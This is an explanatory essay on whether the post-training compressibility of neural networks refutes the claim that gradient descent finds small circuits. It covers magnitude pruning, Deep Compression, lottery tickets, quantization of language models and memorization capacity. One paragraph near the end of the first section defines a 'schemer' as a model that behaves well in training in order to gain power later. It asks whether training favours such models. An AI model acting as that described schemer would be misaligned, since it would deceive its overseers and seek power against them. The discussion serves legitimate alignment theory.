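# Does the compressibility of trained neural networks show that gradient descent does not minimize circuit size?

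## The claim that training finds small circuits, and what compression measures

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. An input such as an image or a sentence enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and the last layer gives the answer. Engineers set the weights by gradient descent. They start from random values, measure the network's error on example data (the loss), work out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and move all the weights a small step that way, often repeating the process millions of times. Backpropagation computes these directions efficiently. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, is the usual variant, which estimates them from a small batch of examples at each step.

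Such a network is also a circuit in the computer scientist's sense, meaning a set of simple operations wired together so that the output of one feeds the next. Some researchers hold that training amounts to a search for small circuits. If so, that would help explain why networks with billions of weights predict well on new data even though they have ample room to memorize their training data. But after training, engineers can often delete many of the weights (pruning) or store them in fewer bits (quantization) and lose little accuracy. This seems to conflict with the claim, because if gradient descent had found the smallest circuit, there would be nothing to delete.

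### Who holds the claim

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the claim its strongest form in *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play* (2018), a lecture for a course at MIT. He argued that the shortest program that does very well on some data gives the best possible predictions, because it has extracted all the regularity in the data. Nobody knows how to find that program, since a small edit to a program can change its behaviour completely. Circuits with adjustable weights are easier to search, because one can change the weights little by little until the predictions fit. Sutskever said that backpropagation can find "the best small circuit" for the problem this way. He acknowledged that the search does not always work, and that one can design artificial data sets on which it fails, but he did not think this was a problem in practice.

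A theorem supports the part of this argument about programs, but the part about circuits relies on the observation that training works. Training would also work if it found a large circuit that fit the data and predicted well.

By 2023, in a talk transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, Sutskever was instead describing SGD on a big network as a search over programs, and the result as a "miniature Kolmogorov compressor". (The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.) He said that bigger networks approximate the ideal compressor better. A bigger network is a bigger circuit, so his claim was now about short descriptions rather than small circuits.

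Zach Furman gives the fullest recent statement of this claim in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026). He hypothesizes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple, compositional algorithms that explain the data. He defines a program as a solution built from simple pieces that each read only a few inputs, and points out that when the values are discrete, programs built this way are exactly Boolean circuits. Furman is more careful than Sutskever was in 2018. He says that the readable algorithms researchers have found inside trained networks do not establish a consistent bias toward simplicity.

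### Four meanings of size

"Small" can refer to at least four quantities. The first is the number of operations, meaning the multiplications and additions that the network performs on an input. The second is the number of nonzero weights. These two usually rise and fall together, but a filter with nine weights that slides over 1,000 positions in an image performs 9,000 multiplications. Circuit size is the number of elementary operations, or of nonzero weights, that a network needs to compute its function. The third quantity is description length, the number of bits needed to specify a function or a network to a stated precision. The fourth is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which measures how large the weights are rather than how many there are.

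A toy example shows the difference between circuit size and description length. Suppose a hundred thermometers sit in one bath and always give the same reading, and a network has to output the temperature. Network A puts a weight of 1 on a single thermometer and 0 on the other 99. Network B puts 0.01 on every thermometer. Their outputs are identical. We can compare their description lengths with a simple code that uses one bit for whether the rule covers one thermometer or all of them, seven bits to identify the thermometer if it covers only one, and eight bits for the weight.

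| Measure | Network A (one thermometer) | Network B (all hundred) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplications and additions | 1 | 199 |
| Nonzero weights | 1 | 100 |
| Description length in this code | 16 bits | 9 bits |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.01 |

A is far smaller than B by circuit size, but B is smaller by description length and by norm. A different code could reverse the third row, because the choice of code shifts description lengths by a fixed amount and the lengths here are tiny. That shift matters much less for a network that takes millions of bits to describe.

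The same reversal appears in real language models. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) measures a network's description length by recording how it was trained. A "student" network proposes training samples drawn from its own predictions, and a "teacher" network, which has trained on real data, picks one of them. The code stores only the picks. Anyone with the student's starting state and the shared random seed can replay the training and recover the final student exactly, and each pick takes few bits where student and teacher already agree. At a fixed loss, the codes got shorter as the models' parameter count grew about a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of this to the extra computation larger models use in encoding and decoding, so the whole effect should not be read as a property of the learned function.

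They also describe an extreme case to show that a short description can produce a very large circuit. A network with billions of weights starts from random values and is trained on a handful of examples. The seed, the examples and the update rule describe the trained network completely, in very few bits. Yet its weights are typically neither sparse nor easy to factor into smaller matrices, and there is a limit to how coarsely they can be rounded.

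This matters for the claim because the theorems that tie compression to good prediction concern description length. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives the classical reason: any one badly wrong hypothesis is unlikely to agree with many independent examples, and a short description leaves few hypotheses in the running. In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ,

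test error ≤ training error + Δ · √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where L is the description length in bits, n the number of training examples, and Δ the range of the loss. Nothing in the formula counts operations. So the success of trained networks on new data fits well with short descriptions and gives no direct support to small circuits. A proponent could retreat to the weaker claim that training finds large circuits whose weights hold little information, and the pruning results would not embarrass that claim at all.

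### What the training objective contains

A common training objective has two terms:

J(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ loss(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

Here w is the list of weights, f_w is the function the network computes with them, and xᵢ and yᵢ are an example input and its correct output. The first term falls as the network gets more accurate. The second term, weight decay, penalizes the squared norm of w, with a strength λ that the engineer chooses and can set to zero.

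Before training starts, the engineer fixes the number of layers, their width and how they are connected. This architecture determines the number of weights and, for an input of a given length, the number of operations. Gradient descent changes only the values of the weights. A weight that reaches zero keeps its place in the network, and ordinary hardware still performs the multiplication by zero. Using fewer gates does not in itself lower either term of the objective.

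Weight decay is not a substitute for such a term either. In the thermometer example it pushes toward the larger circuit, because moving from A to B cuts the penalty by a factor of a hundred without changing the accuracy. In other cases the penalty is the same for small and large circuits. For example, a hidden unit that outputs zero for negative sums and passes positive sums through unchanged can be split into k copies, with each copy's incoming and outgoing weights divided by √k. The output and the sum of squared weights stay the same, but there are k times as many weights. Weight decay does shrink weights that contribute nothing to accuracy, which can remove useless parts. Furman credits it with driving one small network from memorized answers to a compact algorithm for modular addition, though he doubts how far that explanation applies beyond that setting.

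Furman concedes that the loss function does not include program complexity, but argues that the *effective* circuit can shrink inside a fixed architecture. A "dead" neuron outputs zero on every input, so a network full of dead neurons acts like a smaller network. He compares the network to an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. Every configuration file has the same length in bits, but the resulting circuits differ enormously in complexity.

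That reply seems right, but it shows only that gradient descent *could* favour small circuits without an explicit penalty on size. Whether it does depends on indirect effects: the norm penalty, the small steps training takes, and differences in functions' parameter volume (the share of all possible weight settings that produce a given function).

### The compression gap

Post-hoc compression, the shrinking of a network after training, gives a way to put a number on the slack. Choose a measure of size S, a measure d of how much two networks differ, and a tolerance ε. Let N be the trained network and M the smallest known network with d(M, N) ≤ ε. Then

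compression gap at ε = S(N) / S(M)

If a network with 10 million nonzero weights can be pruned to 1 million within the tolerance, its gap is at least 10. Network B above has a gap of 100 in nonzero weights at a tolerance of zero, because network A meets that tolerance with one hundredth as many.

The word "known" is necessary in that definition because a compressed network proves only that the minimum size is no larger than its own. A smaller network might still exist, and computer scientists know of no efficient method for finding the smallest circuit for an arbitrary function. The true gap may therefore exceed the measured one by an unknown amount. Resistance to pruning is also only weak evidence that a network is near its minimum size, because the pruning method may be poor.

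The tolerance can also cause an error in the other direction, because a looser tolerance admits smaller networks and so inflates the gap. A good test fixes the tolerance beforehand, as one experiment in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does. It compresses networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained to reproduce a formula in two variables, and requires the compressed network's squared error on the formula to be at most 1.05 times the original's. The experiment separately tracks the largest difference between the two networks' outputs, because a compressed network can approximate the formula just as well as the original while producing different outputs. It also puts the untrained, random networks through the same procedure. More studies should include this control, because if random networks shrink as readily as trained ones, the compressibility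 comes from the architecture and is not evidence of what gradient descent favours.

Most work on language models uses a much weaker standard, average accuracy on a benchmark. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gathered 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original and counted the items that one got right and the other got wrong. The median share of such items was 12%, but the median change in accuracy was only 2.2 percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were equal, yet in 128 of these the compressed model got different items right. In the worst case, a third of the answers on a 198-question test switched between right and wrong without changing the score.

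These records come from a public leaderboard and a single vendor, so they do not give an average for quantization in general. The newer models also changed on far fewer items than the older ones (a median of 4.8% against 13.7%). But Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, had already found such "flips" across several compression techniques, and that compressed models did significantly worse at free-form answers even where their benchmark accuracy had held up. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and in no case had the researchers declared in advance how large a difference would count as a match.

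A compressed network may give the right answers through a different mechanism from the original's. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, so that researchers know exactly which mechanism the network uses. After compression, one such network was still almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean the same direction. It had apparently switched from a categorical to a numerical code for positions. Such a compressed network still puts an upper bound on the minimum size for the task, but it does not establish that the trained network already contained the smaller circuit along with parts it did not need.

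### Three readings of the gap

A compression gap well above 1 refutes the literal claim that gradient descent finds the smallest circuit. It settles little else, because three accounts of training all predict such a gap.

On the loose-minimizer reading, gradient descent favours small circuits but stops at a size some constant factor above the minimum. One commenter on Furman's essay, who had done a doctorate in a program synthesis laboratory, held roughly this view, expecting training to find "a simple-ish solution but not the simplest". The reading is testable because the factor is constant; if the factor could vary, a gap of any size would fit. One test is to train networks of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights on the same task, discard the weights whose removal leaves every output unchanged, and count the rest. A count that stays about level would support the reading, while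 one that keeps growing with the starting network would be evidence against it.

On the reachability reading, training prefers smaller circuits, but only among those that gradient descent can reach by small improving steps from a large random start. Some circuits are clearly out of reach, such as Furman's example of a pseudorandom function, a compact procedure whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from chance. An engineer could write one into the weights of a large enough network by hand, but no training run of practical length could find it from examples, or the same method would break modern cryptography. Every reading has to accept that limit. The reachability reading would gain support if training preserved small circuits that it never finds from a random start, once someone had set the weights to them. It would lose support if training regularly settled on a large circuit when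 an unbroken path of loss-lowering steps led to a smaller one.

According to the no-minimizing reading, gradient descent does not favour small circuits at all, and any simplicity in its results is of another kind, such as a short description or a low norm. The clearest evidence against this reading would be a network that already fits its data and then, with weight decay off, keeps replacing its working parts with fewer. Evidence for the reading would be networks that move from a small circuit to a larger one at equal accuracy, as weight decay would make them do in the thermometer example.

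Which reading is right matters for predicting whether advanced AI models will be schemers. A schemer, or deceptively aligned model, behaves well in training in order to gain power later for goals of its own. According to the simplicity argument, training favours simple models, and schemers can have simpler goals. But a schemer also has to work out when to behave, which takes extra operations, so a preference for small circuits may count against it while a preference for short descriptions would not. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger have asked whether even the smallest circuit for a task could be deceptive. The counting argument is that far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so training is likely to produce a schemer. The strength of this argument depends on how strongly gradient descent favours some solutions over others, and on which properties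 it favours.

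## Image classifiers that keep their accuracy after most weights are removed

Researchers had been pruning small networks since around 1990, but the compression gap first looked large in 2015, when a group at Stanford University and NVIDIA removed about nine tenths of the weights from two big image classifiers without losing accuracy. One was AlexNet, which won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The other was VGG-16, a later network with more layers and more than twice as many weights.

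### Magnitude pruning and Deep Compression

The method treats the absolute size of a weight as a guide to its importance. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, describe it in these steps:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. In each layer, set a threshold in proportion to the spread of that layer's weights, and delete every weight below it.
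3. Retrain the surviving weights from the values they already have, taking smaller steps than before. The deleted weights stay at zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy starts to fall.

AlexNet went from 61 million weights to 6.7 million this way, and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million.

Most of that gain depends on retraining, which changes the surviving weights. Without retraining, about half of AlexNet's weights can be removed, smallest first, before accuracy drops. Retraining once after a single large cut reduces the number of weights by a factor of five, and several rounds of cutting and retraining reduce it by a factor of nine. The retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training.

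Pruning reduces the number of operations by less than it reduces the number of weights. AlexNet's convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, do most of the arithmetic with few weights, and they tolerate less pruning than the last three layers, which hold nearly all the weights. Han and colleagues report that operations fell by a factor of three in AlexNet and five in VGG-16, but those reductions include multiplications that hardware could skip because a unit's output is zero. The paper's layer-by-layer figures imply that deleting weights alone cut AlexNet's operations by a factor of about 2.4.

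Later in 2015, *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally) added two stages after pruning. The first, quantization, groups each layer's surviving weights by similar value and gives every weight in a group the same value. Further training then adjusts these shared values. AlexNet used 256 shared values in each convolutional layer and 32 in each of the other layers, so identifying a weight takes 8 or 5 bits, respectively, instead of the original 32. The second stage, Huffman coding, assigns shorter codes to more common values and loses no information.

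| | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduction in weights from pruning | 9× | 13× |
| Reduction in operations | 3× | 5× |
| Reduction in storage, pruning and quantization | 27× | 31× |
| Reduction in storage, with Huffman coding | 35× | 49× |
| Storage before and after | 240 MB, 6.9 MB | 552 MB, 11.3 MB |
| Error before and after | 42.78%, 42.78% | 31.50%, 31.17% |

The 35-fold and 49-fold reductions usually quoted for AlexNet and VGG-16 are reductions in description length. Most of what quantization and coding contribute to them has no bearing on circuit size, because a network with rounded weights still has as many weights and performs as many multiplications. The figures relevant to the claim about small circuits are the 9-fold and 13-fold reductions in the number of weights, or 3-fold and 5-fold if one counts operations. Pruning saves fewer bits than the drop in weights suggests,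 because the file has to record where the remaining weights are. Those positions take up roughly half the storage in the compressed networks.

### Lottery tickets

If 6.7 million weights can do AlexNet's job, it seems wasteful to train 61 million. But early attempts to train the small network directly did worse, and Han and colleagues advised keeping the surviving weights rather than starting them afresh. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the small network can learn by itself if it has the right starting values, and that the large network's random start happens to contain them. To look for such a subnetwork they did the following:

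1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a fraction of the trained weights, smallest first.
4. Rewind each survivor to the value it had in the saved copy.
5. Train the pruned network from there, with the deleted weights held at zero.

Repeating the cycle and removing a modest share of the weights each time (20% in the simplest case) produced smaller networks than removing many weights at once. A pruned network counts as a "winning ticket" if it matches the original's test accuracy in no more training steps than the original took.

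On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with 266,000 weights still matched its original accuracy with 3.6% of them. Three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, stayed above their original accuracy as long as more than 2% of their weights remained. For the deeper VGG-19, the limit was 1.5%. For a version of ResNet-18 that started with only 271,000 weights, it was 11.8%. Networks pruned no further than a moderate size often learned faster than the full network and reached higher accuracy.

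A control experiment kept the ticket's wiring but replaced its original starting weights with new random ones. On MNIST, the accuracy of these networks began to drop at 21% of the original size, compared with 2.9% for the tickets, so the wiring alone does not explain why the tickets work. The tickets' starting weights were not already close to their trained values either, because they moved further during training than the other weights did. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that SGD finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork within a large network, and that large networks train more easily because they contain more candidate subnetworks. They say they did not test this conjecture.

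### The same networks with fresh random weights

In the same year, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) reported nearly the opposite in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. They discarded both the trained and the original starting weights of pruned networks, then trained the same pruned architectures from new random weights. Some runs used as many passes over the data as the large network had, and others used more, to bring the total computation closer to the large network's.

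The answer depended on the kind of pruning. Structured pruning removes whole filters or channels and leaves an ordinary, smaller network. In almost every comparison of this kind, training from fresh weights gave accuracy at least as high as retraining the inherited weights. A pruned ResNet-34 on ImageNet, for example, reached 73.03% from fresh weights and 72.56% from inherited ones. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, as both Han's group and Frankle and Carbin did. On CIFAR, fresh weights matched inherited ones when up to 80% of the weights were removed, given enough training. At 95% the results were mixed, and on ImageNet fresh weights mostly gave lower accuracy. ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.09% from inherited weights but 74.91% from fresh ones.

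Liu and colleagues also reran the lottery ticket test and traced the conflict on CIFAR to the learning rate, the size of the training steps. With 95% of VGG-16's weights removed and a small initial learning rate of 0.01, accuracy was 92.58% from the original starting values and 91.83% from fresh ones. At the more usual rate of 0.1, both scores were higher, at 93.18% and 93.05%, and the difference between them was within the noise. Frankle and Carbin also found no advantage for the original values in deep networks at 0.1, but they recovered winning tickets in VGG-19 with warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero.

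The two papers agree on more than their abstracts suggest. Frankle and Carbin repeated the fresh-weights test on VGG-19 and confirmed that accuracy doesn't drop with up to 80% of the weights removed. Their claim is about removal beyond that point, where they found tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights and fresh starts did much worse. Liu and colleagues tested the same network on CIFAR-10 with up to 95% removed, and even at 95% fresh weights did as well as inherited ones when trained for longer (93.63% accuracy, against 93.34%). So for VGG-19 the original starting weights seem to matter only somewhere past 95% removal. Both groups discard the large network's *trained* values and still reach full accuracy over much of the range. Both also found that the choice of connections can matter, since sparse networks with randomly chosen connections did worse than pruned ones. In many ResNets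 and DenseNets, however, an evenly spread pattern did about as well as the one found by pruning.

Later work has mostly narrowed the claim that a pruned network trains well enough from fresh weights. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that several newer pruning methods, including its own, beat retraining from random weights. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) limits the claim to pruning that removes filters at ratios fixed in advance for each layer. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) found in its own comparison that inherited weights generally did better, by a wide margin on ImageNet. Finding a lottery ticket can require training a network 15 times or more, and *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed efficiency, scalability and the lack of an agreed experimental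 setting as open issues.

### Hard to find, or merely not preferred?

The argument over starting values helps distinguish the readings of the gap. If the reachability reading is right, a small network with fresh random weights should fail where the large one succeeds. If the loose-minimizer reading is right, the small network should train well, because nothing in particular blocks the small circuit. That success would be equally consistent with the no-minimizing reading, so it counts against reachability without showing that training favors small circuits.

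On CIFAR-10, a VGG-19 with only 5% of its convolutional weights trains well from fresh values. The difficulty of finding a small circuit is therefore a poor explanation for the other 95%, though it could explain the remaining reduction from 5% to 1.5%, a further factor of about three. On ImageNet, this difficulty can set in much earlier. ResNet-50 lost more than a point of accuracy with 60% of its weights removed, but VGG-16 lost only 0.2 points at the same level of pruning. These mixed results from two networks are weak evidence that the difficulty explains more of the gap on harder tasks.

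The reachability reading is about training that starts from a large network, but the control starts from a small one. A circuit might be easy to find when only its own weights are present and hard to find among millions of others that start at random values and interfere. AlexNet is better evidence on this point, because removing half its weights without retraining does not reduce its accuracy. This gives no sign that the large network would have to get worse before it could get smaller. The loss could still rise along the way, since accuracy is a different measure and Han's group did not track the loss. I think the loss barely depended on those weights, in which case gradient descent would have had little tendency to move them toward zero or away from it.

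### Wider networks keep more of their weights

The other test of the loose-minimizer reading is whether the number of needed weights stays about the same as the starting network grows. This test does not depend on the weights' starting values.

Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) came close to running this test in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*. They trained networks without weight decay, at widths from a tenth of the default to five times the default, then deleted the smallest weights in each layer, 2% at a time, until accuracy had dropped by 5%. They did not retrain the networks, because they wanted to measure the circuit that training had built rather than the smallest one that could replace it. The table gives their results for a fully connected network on MNIST, trained to the same loss at every width. The last column is the product of the two before it.

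| Width | Weights | Share still needed | Weights still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1× | 23,920 | 70.6% | about 17,000 |
| 0.5× | 125,600 | 50.7% | about 64,000 |
| 1× | 266,200 | 43.3% | about 115,000 |
| 2× | 592,400 | 39.0% | about 231,000 |
| 5× | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | about 622,000 |

The widest network needed 32% of its weights. It would have needed only 6% if the needed circuit had stayed the size it was at the default width. From the narrowest network to the widest, the total number of weights grew 81-fold and the number needed grew about 37-fold, even though the narrowest network could already do the task. After pruning, the widest network was still larger than the *unpruned* network at double width. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the needed share did not fall when the width doubled from the default (53.1% at the default width, 54.4% at double).

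This growth counts against the constant factor, but part of it may come from how Schoots and colleagues counted the needed weights. A network that averages the hundred thermometers from the previous section needs only one of them, but deleting most of its weights without adjusting the rest ruins the output, so this kind of pruning would count nearly every weight as needed. If wide networks spread one job over many similar units, this method will overstate how many weights they need.

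Image classifiers do spread jobs across units in this way. In *Frivolous Units* (2021), Casper, Boix and colleagues counted two kinds of surplus unit in networks from a quarter to four times the usual width. Units count as prunable if the network can lose them at random and still give the same answer at least 80% of the time. They count as redundant if their activity is close to a weighted sum of the activity of other units in the layer. In nearly every setting, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, of redundant units, or of both. On ImageNet, the number of prunable units more than tripled with each doubling. The choice of random starting weights affected which kind appeared.

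Casper and colleagues show that the numbers of prunable and redundant units in untrained random networks should grow only in proportion to width. Training must therefore cause the faster growth seen in trained networks, and this is the best evidence among these experiments that gradient descent limits the effective size of a wide network. It does so only partially, since the number of units that are neither prunable nor redundant also rose, though it less than doubled. Prunable and redundant units increased about as much in networks that had memorized randomly assigned labels, so the tendency does not depend on the data having a simple pattern. Weight decay and other explicit penalties made only a modest difference.

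Neither experiment combined merging redundant units with pruning the remainder. Until someone does that across a range of network widths, it is uncertain how fast the needed circuit grows as networks get wider. Given both papers, it most likely grows more slowly than the network but still substantially. Gradient descent would not produce that growth if it kept circuits within a fixed factor of the minimum size.

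### Were the removed weights idle?

In the MNIST network that Han and colleagues pruned, some of the removed weights clearly had almost no effect, because they were attached to the blank margins of the image. The surviving weights in the first layer attach mostly to pixels in the middle, where the digits are.

Heavier pruning does reduce accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several levels of pruning and compared each group with 30 unpruned networks. At 90% pruning, average accuracy fell from 76.68% to 72.60%. In 637 of the 1,000 categories, the change in accuracy differed significantly from that overall fall, and the categories that did worse than it diverged from it far more, on average, than those that did better. On about a tenth of the test images, the pruned group's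 most common answer differed from the unpruned group's.

The images affected by pruning were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.81% of them correctly. When 85 people examined a sample of images, they judged that 44% of the affected ones required a fine distinction between similar categories, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the unaffected ones. A fifth of the affected images had a label that was wrong or that nobody could have worked out from the picture. Pruning therefore changed both guesswork on images with no good answer and real skill at rare or subtle cases.

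The paper gives too little weight to how many of its results for light compression could be due to chance. Testing 1,000 categories at the 5% significance level should flag about 50 by chance. Storing the weights in 16 bits, which changes them very little, flagged 58, and pruning 30% of the weights flagged 68. The count of changed images is also well above zero even when the weights barely change, at 2,019 for 16-bit storage compared with 1,819 for 30% pruning. By this test, the first 30% of weights removed seem to contribute little or nothing. At 50% pruning, 170 categories were flagged, which chance does not explain, although average accuracy had fallen by less than a percentage point.

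Hooker's group pruned gradually during training, so they compared groups of networks rather than a single network before and after pruning. These comparisons show that networks with most of their weights missing tend to be worse at particular things, but not what any particular deleted weight used to do. Hooker and colleagues add that the pruned networks did less well on blurred, noisy or unusual photographs. Similarly, Singh's 2026 comparisons found that language models with equal scores often gave different answers. The factors of 9 and 13 for AlexNet and VGG-16 are based on error rates alone, and would probably be smaller if the pruned networks also had to give the same answers on the same images.

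## Language models under pruning and quantization

AlexNet and VGG-16 needed only about a tenth of their weights, but language models have far more to learn. They predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text, and developers can supply almost any amount of text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that takes up about 32 gigabytes and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. Such a model could nearly always use a spare weight to improve its predictions slightly. If image classifiers are compressible because they ran out of things to learn, the compression gap should be smaller for language models.

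### How few bits a weight needs

Developers usually train language models with 16 bits per weight and can round the weights to fewer bits afterwards. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 76 rounded models on 11 benchmarks. They report the percentage of the original's above-chance accuracy that each rounded model keeps, so 100 means no loss and 0 means guessing. The table shows their results for five sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, rounded with GPTQ, a method that tries to change each layer's output as little as possible.

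| Bits per weight | 0.6B weights | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

If models may lose up to 5% of their above-chance accuracy, the three larger ones can be quantized from 16 bits to 4, which reduces their description length by a factor of about 4. The two smaller ones shrink only to 8 bits, a factor of 2, although they might have stayed within the tolerance at 5 or 6 bits. The result also depends heavily on the quantization method. At 3 bits, Qwen3-8B keeps 38% of its above-chance accuracy under plain rounding and 91% under SpQR, the best of the four methods that Zhou and colleagues tried.

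The collapse at 2 bits can be avoided. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) presents a method that restricts each weight to three values (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits) after tuning on 4 million tokens. On four mathematics and coding tasks, the average score of its version of Qwen3-1.7B was about 90% of that of the best earlier three-valued reasoning model. This comparison gives no tolerance relative to the original Qwen3-1.7B, so it cannot be used to calculate a compression gap.

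These figures all concern description length, but pruning bears more directly on circuit size. Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh reported in 2023 that their SparseGPT method could remove at least half the weights of very large language models in one pass, without retraining and with little loss of accuracy. Removing half the weights gives a gap of 2 in nonzero weights, about the same as for AlexNet without retraining. But OPT-175B, one of their main test models, was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, compared with nearly 2,000 for the Llama 3 model above.

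### Does longer training use up the slack?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how much the loss itself rises when training length varies. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then rounded the weights with GPTQ. The rise in loss, δ, closely followed the formula

δ = C · (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) · e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C, a, b and c positive constants fitted to the results. The exponents a and b came out similar, so the damage depends mainly on D/N, the number of tokens per parameter. Setting b equal to a and solving for P gives the bits needed to stay within a chosen rise in loss:

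P ≈ c · [ ln(C/δ) + a · ln(D/N) ]

By this formula, each tenfold increase in tokens per parameter raises the number of bits a weight needs by the same amount, so the gap in description length narrows slowly as training gets longer. With coarse enough rounding, extra training can make the rounded model worse, because the damage from rounding grows faster than the benefit of more data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so rounding can safely discard less. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached the same conclusion from more than 1,500 rounded models, though its experiments with the Pythia model family covered only 300 billion training tokens.

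Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that both papers mistook an effect of the learning rate for an effect of data. Developers reduce the learning rate toward the end of training. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from rounding rose early on, stayed roughly level over about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and jumped only when the rate was reduced. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on various amounts of data, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens, holding the rate constant and then reducing it at the end of each run. Rounding to 4 bits did similar damage to the final models from all the runs.

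When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, they found that changing the learning-rate schedule could reduce both the loss and the damage from rounding. This weakens the objection that models may become fragile because they become better, which is based on the loss also dropping fastest when the learning rate falls. The damage still grew with the amount of training data in their 70-million-parameter model, though more slowly than under the original schedule. Longer training therefore probably uses some spare capacity, but the schedule contributed much to the steep rise in the 2024 results. Sensitivity to rounding is thus an unreliable measure of how much of its capacity a network uses. For example, averaging several trained versions of the OLMo 2 models gave a network that was easier to round than any of them.

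### How much a weight can store

Morris and colleagues measured capacity more directly, by training small transformers on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern to learn. They calculated the number of bits a model had memorized about a string as 704 minus the number needed to encode the string using the model's predictions. As they added strings, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure was roughly the same for models from 100,000 to 20 million parameters.

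This kind of experiment can give a lower bound on the size of the compressed network, which pruning experiments cannot do. Random strings cannot be compressed, so a network that stores 3.5 bits of them per weight cannot shrink below 3.5 bits per weight without losing some. A network filled to capacity and stored at 16 bits per weight can therefore be compressed by a factor of at most about 4.6. At 32 bits the limit is about 8.4, because doubling the precision raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Nearly all of this increase comes from the number format the engineer chose, so it is not evidence about what gradient descent favours.

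The same measurements suggest that a network filled to capacity needs most of its weights. Capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a network with half as many would store about half as much, unless another method packed more into each weight than ordinary training does. This is possible because gradient descent may not find the best packing and the measured capacity is only a lower bound.

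Other experiments found different capacities. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts that a model saw 1,000 times each. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits with random data and its own small transformers. So the 3.6 bits found in one set-up is not a constant for all transformers.

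None of this shows that training on ordinary text fills a language model to capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could memorize about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2,000 the size of its training text, but training may not have used all of that capacity. One comparison hints that some models have room left. *Physics of Language Models* found that rounding to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7, whereas Qwen3-14B kept 98% of its above-chance accuracy at 4 bits. Qwen3-14B may store less than it could, but it's also possible that the benchmarks test mostly common facts or that GPTQ rounds better than the method used in that paper.

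When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models used their spare capacity mostly to memorize individual passages, until it ran out. With still larger data sets, they memorized less about each passage and began to predict new text better. One explanation in the paper is that a model without room for every passage has to share information between them. If so, the models learned general rules because they were short of space.

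### Spare room or the next useful pattern

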